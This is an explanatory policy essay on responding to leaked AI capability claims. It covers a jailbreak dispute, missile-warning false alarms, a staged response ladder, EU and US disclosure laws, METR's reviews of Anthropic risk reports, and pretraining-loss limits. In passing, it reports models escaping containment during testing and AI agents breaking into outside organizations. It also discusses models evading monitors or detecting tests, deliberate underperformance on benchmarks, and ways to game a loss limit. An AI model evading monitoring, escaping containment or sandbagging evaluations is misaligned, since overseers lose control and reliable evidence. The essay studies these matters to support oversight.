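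That was a good reason to investigate quickly, but it did not show that the jailbreak gave anyone access to the weapon. To find out, testers had to check whether older models could do the same tasks. Anthropic said it had done this by the evening of June 12. Government testers might have needed a few days. Waiting for them carried some risk, because Fable was already in public use, but a short check would have addressed the point the two sides disagreed on.

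The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The officials may have had a stronger case than Amazon's report suggests. Because they did not publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether they did or whether, as critics feared, the administration was continuing an earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

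There is also no sign that Amazon wanted this result. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. A private report can prompt a policy response even when the person passing it on doesn't want to control what follows.

### Missile warning

A rule that requires confirmation is hardest to follow when a threat leaves only minutes to respond. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, and the American rule was still to confirm an attack before answering it. The technical term, according to the military commentary site Warrior Maven, is "dual phenomenology", which means that two kinds of sensor relying on different physical effects must both indicate an attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors, and radars on the ground then track the missiles.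 A reflection that causes a false alarm in an infrared detector is unlikely to cause one in a radar.

Some invented figures illustrate how much a second kind of sensor can help. Suppose that each kind registers 90% of real attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on a day without one. A signal from one sensor then has a likelihood ratio of 900. If the prior odds of an attack that day are one to a million, that signal raises the probability to only about 0.09%. If the other kind also registers an attack and its errors are independent, the two ratios multiply to 810,000 and the probability rises to about 45%. But if every false alarm comes from a fault that triggers both sensors, the second signal adds nothing and the probability stays near 0.09%.

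Some false alarms began with a sensor. On October 3, 1979, a radar detected an orbiting rocket and falsely reported a launch, according to The Harvard Crimson. But the most publicized false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from the computer system that handled the warnings. On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a huge Soviet attack entered the live warning system of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. GAO, the congressional auditor, later called this inadvertent. Screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighter jets took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert, The Harvard Crimson reported. Accounts of how long NORAD took to recognize the mistake range from three minutes, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, to eight, in the Archive's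 documents. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, it was also on November 9 that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. He was about to telephone President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

The following year, one faulty component in NORAD's computer system caused three more false alarms. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, lists one of six seconds on May 28, one of about 30 minutes on June 3 and another on June 6. Engineers changed the program after the June 3 alarm so that it would recognize the error if it recurred, but on June 6 it did not immediately do so. Bomber crews started their engines during these alarms, according to Time, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that nobody would take "irretrievable actions" on the basis of ambiguous computer data.

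Brown's distinction explains how the system could tolerate so many errors. Confirmation was required to launch missiles, but crews could start their engines without it. The Crimson counted 148 conferences that officers called between January 1979 and June 1980 because their displays seemed to show a possible attack. Another five conferences went as far as a formal threat assessment. Officers had never called a missile attack conference, the next stage. In 1985 GAO testified that false events were still occurring.

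An official dealing with an AI leak has nothing like those two sensors. Two news reports may share one source. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), for example, relied on the *Wall Street Journal* for Amazon's role, so it did not independently confirm that role. In June, officials may also have treated repeated reports as independent evidence. At least six companies called them, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. If the other callers were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added almost no new evidence.

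A proper second source of evidence would be an outside tester with access to the model and the developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers do allow deeper access, they can influence what the testers examine and publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company, but it describes the top two as not yet feasible. An official who insists on that much certainty before acting would have to wait until such audits become possible.

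A missile warning is confirmed or refuted within the hour, because the missiles either arrive or do not, whereas a claim about an AI model can stay unresolved for months while people keep using the model. The United States could also wait for radar confirmation because it had built its nuclear forces to survive a first strike and retaliate. A hospital running vulnerable software has no comparable protection, and if the leaked table is accurate, attackers may reach it before the testers finish.

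## The case for small, reversible steps while the evidence is checked

During the false alarms of June 1980, bomber crews started their engines without waiting for confirmation, but they did not attack. An official with a leaked score table can also take limited steps before it is verified, such as recording the claim, telephoning the developer and arranging a test. She wastes a few hours if the table is forged, but if it is genuine, the test starts days earlier than it would have otherwise.

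Responding to early evidence involves several decisions that need different standards of evidence, though people who argue over whether to act or wait tend to treat it as one. A 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability is a poor reason to withdraw it from customers, but an excellent reason to make a phone call. Early steps, such as testing, also produce the evidence needed to decide on later ones. People who want proof before any restriction and people who would restrict the model immediately should therefore both want testing to start.

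### A ladder of responses

A staged response sets out such steps in advance. The version below has six. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Lapses after | Ends sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | A claim specific enough to check | 90 days | The source turns out to be a forger |
| Ask the developer for data | The claim would matter if true and is not an obvious fake | 7 days | The data clearly contradict the claim |
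| Order an urgent test | The developer's answer leaves the question open, or there is no answer | 14 days | The model fails tasks that anything with the capability could do |
| Tighten security | Early results or internal records make the capability a serious possibility | 30 days | Further tests rule the capability out |
| Restrict access | Independent testers reproduce the dangerous behavior, and models already in public use cannot match it | 30 days | New safeguards block the behavior |
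| Pause development | The capability is confirmed, and security and access limits are not containing it | 14 days | The developer shows that its safeguards hold |

The steps are ordered by how much disruption each would cause if the claim were false. Customers barely notice tighter security, so it comes before restricted access. OpenAI took that step with Astra when it could not yet rule out the capability. The fifth row's comparison with other models would have addressed the main dispute over Fable 5.

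A developer may refuse to hand over its data because it is hiding an alarming result or because it is protecting trade secrets. Since either motive is possible, a refusal justifies a test but not yet a restriction.

When a time limit runs out, the measure ends unless someone produces new evidence for keeping it. The official can also skip steps. If the first news is a demonstration by the government's own testers, she has no reason to spend a week asking for data.

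Under this arrangement, those who favor acting early and those who favor waiting can agree on the first three steps and still disagree about how much evidence the last three need.

A government also has to set up these graduated steps before it needs them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option to roll back or shut down a system. It examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Officials in the other countries might have no one to contact and no authority to order a test.

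### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed legal version of this idea. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel may do this when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

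"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The article does not exclude a leaked table.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the panel must vote for an alert, which means at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to start using its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start when the alert is complete, and if the Office asks for more information, the alert isn't complete until that information arrives. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert. The regulation sets no deadline for the panel's vote.

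If the Office decides to proceed, it can use three powers:

- Under Article 91, the Commission may request documents and information. The panel can ask for such a request without issuing an alert if a third of its members agree.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which advises on the Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and to demand access to the model, including its source code. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing and safeguards.
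- Under Article 93, the Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act.

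The standard of evidence mostly rises with the burden of the measure, from a suspicion to a substantiated concern. The exception is withdrawing a model, the most burdensome measure. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, a request for safeguards requires a prior evaluation, but the only stated condition for a request to withdraw a model is that it be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would find it hard to defend a withdrawal without an evaluation, but a well-designed set of measures would put the strictest condition on the most burdensome one.

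An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Article 52* lets the developer ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This is a weak rule for ending the designation, which continues until the developer asks and the Commission agrees. Designation matters mainly for models below the computing threshold, since models above it normally have these duties already.

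The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full powers a year later. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so nobody could have issued an alert in the first ten months of that period.

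The European Commission has used the lower steps without an alert. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough. Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

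The Office made further requests after AI agents broke into outside organizations. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, and it then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked both companies about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

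The official's leaked table shows a gap in this system, because it concerns an unreleased model and the Act, as the Future of Life Institute points out, covers developers that place a model on the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that the October investigation also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, the EU's ladder starts only after release, which is too late to address dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

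### Early-warning thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, sets an alert threshold below the critical level of capability, as a buffer for models that may reach that level before the next round of tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework names "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the level for cyberattacks from version 3.0 of the framework. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

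The gap has to cover two delays, the time until the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous once they can complete 40-hour tasks, that the developer tests every three months, and that safeguards take another three months to build. The alert must then go off six months ahead. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, the alert belongs at

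40 / 2^(6/*d*) hours.

The threshold is about 22 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and about 14 hours at the recent doubling time of four months. A threshold that left enough time two years ago may leave too little now, even if the danger level hasn't changed. The formula also assumes steady growth, and a sudden jump could carry a model past both the threshold and the danger level between tests.

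In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of further training. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Speeding up this work was a small step taken on weak evidence, and Gemini's users lost nothing by it.

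Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that developers know when they are approaching one. Google's wording for the cyber level contains no number. Google must decide what counts as severe harm before it can decide what counts as nearly severe, so outsiders can't easily check whether the alert leaves enough time.

### Aid that arrives before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have more experience paying for early action. Under forecast-based financing, the Red Cross and United Nations agencies agree in advance which forecast will trigger funding, how much money will be released, and what it will pay for. In July 2020, the UN's emergency fund provided about $5 million when forecasters predicted severe flooding along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. A first forecast, about ten days ahead, was the signal for agencies to prepare. A second, more reliable forecast about five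 days ahead was the signal to start distributing aid, and families received cash before the water peaked.

Aid workers sometimes act on a forecast of a flood that does not come. They call this acting in vain, and they budget for it. A fund that expects to act ten times and be right six times needs enough money for all ten. Red Cross plans can include a stop mechanism, which halts the remaining steps if a later forecast no longer shows the danger. The agencies also choose actions that do some good even without a flood, such as giving cash to poor families. Similarly, updating a hospital's software helps even if the leaked table was a forgery.

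Flood triggers are easier to evaluate than triggers based on AI leaks, because forecasters can run them against decades of past weather and count how often they would have gone off without a flood. Nobody has a comparable record for AI leaks, so an official cannot yet say how many wasted tests to plan for. She could start one by logging every claim and its outcome, which is a good reason to keep the first step of the ladder even when a claim looks weak.

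### Planted leaks

Companies have more reason to fake a rival's test scores than anyone has to fake the level of a river. If leaked tables reliably led to pauses, a company could easily delay a rival by leaking false scores.

Forgeries would also make genuine leaks less informative. In the earlier example, a table had a 5% chance of surfacing even if the claim was false. If forgers raise that to 15%, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, and a forecaster who started at 10% should move only to 25%.

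The best protection against forged leaks is to limit what a leak can trigger. On the ladder above, a leak alone can trigger only a log entry, a request for data and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, a test. Any stronger step depends on the developer's records or a tester's own results, which a forger cannot easily alter. A forged table would still take up some of the developer's time, and many of them would take up a lot, but they would not take a product off the market.

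A rival might instead leak something true. The official should still test the model, because the leaker's motive doesn't make the capability less dangerous. She should also put the same questions to the leaker's competitors, including whichever company seems to benefit from the leak. Otherwise, companies whose rivals leak more will get more scrutiny, even when other companies' models are equally capable.

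### Steps that stay, and steps that go no further

Temporary measures often become permanent, and an expiry date does not always prevent this. The US Congress attached expiry dates to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date works only if renewing the measure is harder than letting it lapse. Someone other than the official who imposed a restriction should decide whether to renew it, and renewal should require evidence that was not available the first time. The EU's designation instead requires the developer to present new reasons for ending it.

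The opposite danger is that small steps replace large ones. An official who has logged a claim, called a company and ordered a test can point to a lot of activity, even if the hospitals are still exposed. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises, then ranked them under different decision rules. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, so a government could begin with them before deciding how much risk it would accept. But when the researchers counted only measures that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, more than any other measure. The ratings were the team's own, with at most two per case, and the team does not put much weight on the exact ranking.

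When the 14 days for a test run out, the official must either close the case or move to the next step, and record why. If the testers have not finished because the developer obstructed them, she should move to tighter security, since closing the case would reward the obstruction. This rule will not help if the harm arrives within hours. She must then skip steps or accept that responding one step at a time is too slow.

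Caution about large steps is sometimes justified. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. A mistaken request for data, made in private, does far less of this damage than a mistaken shutdown.

### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

The higher steps may require several companies or countries to act together, and uncertainty can prevent that. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate negotiations, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed.

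Suppose, for example, that ten countries can each spend up to $20 billion on preventing a disaster that would cost each of them $50 billion. If everyone knows that prevention takes exactly $150 billion, and nine countries have spent $15 billion each, the tenth gains by spending the last $15 billion because it avoids a $50 billion loss. But if the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 billion to $200 billion, each extra billion spent within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $5 billion to the ten countries together but only $500 million to the country that pays for it, so each country prefers to hold back.

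AI developers face a similar problem if they are unsure which capability makes a joint pause necessary. Each would bear all the losses from its own delay but share the benefit with everyone else. The lower steps of the ladder largely avoid this problem, because a government can log a claim or test a model without waiting for anyone else. For the higher steps, Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. Some might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

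A registry can set an agreed point that everyone can observe, in place of the point where the danger really begins, which remains unknown. A large enough bond makes holding back expensive. But the registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha expects resistance because vague triggers preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

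## The case for replacing leaks with required disclosure

A leaked score table can move a market because outsiders usually have no better evidence. If developers had to publish results from the same tests every quarter, an official could compare a leaked table with earlier results to see whether the new scores fit the trend. A forger would have to make fake scores consistent with months of published data. On this view, governments should change what developers publish before leaks occur, rather than focus on how to react to them.

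Stock markets offer a precedent for required disclosure. Rumors about profits circulate all the time, but a listed company must soon publish its accounts, on a fixed schedule and in a required format, even if the quarter was bad. AI developers mostly decide which tests to report, so a leak may be the only way for a bad result to become public.

### Reports, evaluators and employees

Scheduled reporting would make developers commit to their measures before they know the results. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition contained news that could otherwise have leaked. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* highlighted an unreleased model that staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. A security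 blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted a gap in the company's classifiers, which automatically screen for dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic had failed to notice it earlier.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports. He found the August report mildly reassuring, as long as Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of a voluntary report cannot check for such omissions, which is the main reason to require specific contents by law.

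Scheduled reporting also adds delay. If developers report quarterly, a capability that appears at a random time is reported about six weeks later on average, and it may well leak first. A disclosure rule therefore also needs to require developers to announce within days that they have crossed a threshold.

Outside evaluators can check the published figures only as far as their access allows. An evaluator who receives only the report can judge whether its argument holds together, while one who works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, can also question the researchers and look for results the report omits. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants Congress to require such embedded evaluators, one of five elements he thinks any federal AI law should contain.

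Protected channels are for employees who know that a report is misleading. If an employee takes one alarming table to a regulator instead of a reporter, the regulator can demand the rest of the results, and the law can forbid her employer to punish her. The public learns of the problem later, if at all, but the regulator has a much better chance than a reporter of finding out whether it is real.

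### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

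The law also covers models that only their developer can use. Large developers must send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of a model, normally every three months. But the law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymized yearly totals of incidents. The Office's files might help a Californian official evaluate a leaked table, but forecasters can't see those files and would be no better off than before.

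SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These provisions don't protect employees who go to the press, or engineers with other duties who happen to see a bad result. However, California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

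New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in its amended form on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties to publish a framework, allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's labor law, which protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

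Congress could still override both laws. People disagree about whether a federal AI law should do so, and Amodei wants any such law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports show how much an outsider can correct a company's account. Both reviews address the danger that models will automate research and development.

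In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR examined the report along with unpublished material and concluded that the evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had surveyed how people used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

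METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence that arrived after the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. Without that evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR revised its review to match corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the review apparently improved the public record. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model.

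METR saw far more when it examined the August report, because Anthropic gave it a private version and a great deal of other unpublished data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems) quotes METR's list of this material, which includes measurements from training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

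The public version of the August report put the acceleration of progress at "less than a factor of 2", and 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

"Less than 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, so a reader who took it to mean a comfortable margin would have been badly misled by a true statement. No one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for October ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the October assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

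A company can select evidence even in a long, regular and often candid official report, much as a leaker does with a table. A disclosure law could prevent this case by requiring the estimate, its range and the calculation behind it, since stating only which side of a line the estimate falls on hides the margin. Speed also matters, because forecasters had only the company's wording for most of the autumn, until METR published its correction on November 5, 12 weeks after the report and five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

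### Pretraining loss

In late 2026 two developers began publishing their models' pretraining loss, which they had long treated as secret. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. If the model assigns the actual next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average across tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

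Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In the two examples it is 2 and 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among that many equally likely tokens.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

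The data were immediately useful to outsiders. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code, which it admits is small (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. But because the figures are public, people can argue about them, which they could not do with a rumor that "pretraining is working again".

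Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, pointed out that his charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anyone could now read from an official chart a fact that an employee might have leaked a month earlier.

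### How to get around a limit

Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

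| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss is not necessarily weak.

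Developers can also easily falsify the figure, according to the summary of Kaplan's argument in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026). They can change the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

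A developer could also cheat more modestly. Suppose the minimum legal loss is 0.88 and a developer's model has a loss of 0.85. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to raise its loss by 50 on only those tokens, the average rises by 0.05 to 0.90. The model is then legal and still writes everything else as well as before.

An auditor who read the training code would catch that trick, but some changes have innocent explanations. For example, a developer might switch to longer tokens. If a passage that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 900, and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, its loss per token rises from 0.85 to 0.94. The auditor can correct for this by measuring loss per character. Auditors would have more difficulty with a developer that replaces next-token prediction with another training objective. Larsen and colleagues think it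 may be unclear in such cases what counts as gaming, and they want competent auditors and an independent party to adjudicate.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that a company has made but not yet used. Someone could steal these discoveries, or the company could use them all at once when the limit ends.

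They still support the proposal because a delay has value even if companies later make up some of the lost ground, and because others can amend a crude standard once it exists. These are reasonable arguments for using loss as one measure among several, but loss would be hard to defend as the only measure in a binding rule after the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3.

Laws that rely on computing power already have this problem. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in January 2025 that most AI laws assumed models improved through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any training after the original run. Kaplan has disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than that. Some of the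 strongest models in the world may therefore fall outside the definition, and Anthropic may not have been legally obliged to publish risk summaries for them.

### Anthropic's proposed measures

Kaplan wants developers to share their loss figures and to track three other things as well:

- how capable a model is after all its training, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, according to direct tests
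- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He also wants third-party auditors inside the laboratories, because outsiders cannot otherwise verify figures for models they have no access to.

The capability score fixes the most obvious fault in a loss limit because it would rank o3 above GPT-4.5. Moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would no longer help a company stay under the limit. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the benchmarks in the index, or choose settings that hold it back. Tests for evasion are unreliable if models can tell when they are being tested. The dispute over 1.97 also shows that any estimate of research speed leaves a lot of room for argument. Still, a company that wanted to cheat would have to distort several figures at once and keep them consistent, and auditors could rerun the tests. That is much harder than hiding the letter Z, though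 a determined company might manage it.

The proposal was less specific about consequences. Kaplan suggested that the measures could support a rule from Amodei that would make a laboratory wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Someone would still have to decide how many days a given set of figures justified.

### Trade secrets and rivals

Companies object that disclosure gives away their secrets and may speed up the race it is meant to slow. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing a training method that lets rivals catch up may make the public less safe.

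The argument is much stronger for methods than for results. A loss curve doesn't reveal a company's methods, and it gives competitors only a rough idea of where the company stands, because each company measures loss on its own data and only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would help OpenAI's competitors but decided that shared safety measures mattered more. Anthropic published its curve within two weeks of his essay. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report contained similar figures. If he was right, Anthropic was willing to publish in early December what it had treated as confidential in early November, and regulators should not simply accept a company's first account of what it must keep secret.

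SB 53 lets a developer cut trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated a similar right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected METR's findings. Readers can then at least see where information is missing. The official would be better served if a regulator could also see the whole document within days.

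### Evaluators who need the company's permission

An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. METR is open about its working terms. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it free access to models. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, it worked without pay and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

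Anthropic had greater rights over another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed that the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led only to small changes that altered none of the conclusions. METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic over the February survey and the August wording, despite depending on the company. But a company that allows one critical review may still decline the next, and readers cannot know how many reviews an evaluator softened or never began.

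A law could remove much of this pressure by giving evaluators a right of access, paying them from a levy on all large developers, and letting a regulator settle disputes over redactions. SB 53 does none of these things. It requires large developers to state how much they used outside evaluators, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

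## How much a selected result can tell us

Where the law does not force developers to publish everything, outsiders have to judge a model from results that somebody selected. If selected results were nearly worthless, a leak would give nobody a reason to change an estimate, and the cases for waiting and for required disclosure would both be much stronger. But if readers can correct for the selection, a leak still supports some probability that the model has the capability. Even a modest probability is enough for the lower steps of a staged response, and sometimes for a warning.

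### The chance of seeing the report

A likelihood ratio must be based on what the forecaster learned. From a leaked table, she learns that somebody released a table in which the model passed a test. The ratio must therefore compare how probable that release is if the model has the capability with how probable it is if the model lacks it, which depends only partly on the test's accuracy.

Suppose a model with the capability passes a certain test 90% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time. If an independent tester runs the test once and has promised to publish either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a prior of 10% to 50%. Now suppose the result comes from someone who can choose among several tests and settings and will release only a flattering result. They might find one 90% of the time if the model has the capability and 45% of the time if it doesn't.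 The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the release should raise the same prior to only 18%.

Repeated attempts alone can cause a drop this large. If someone runs the original test *n* times and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^*n* for a model without the capability and 1 − 0.1^*n* for a model with it.

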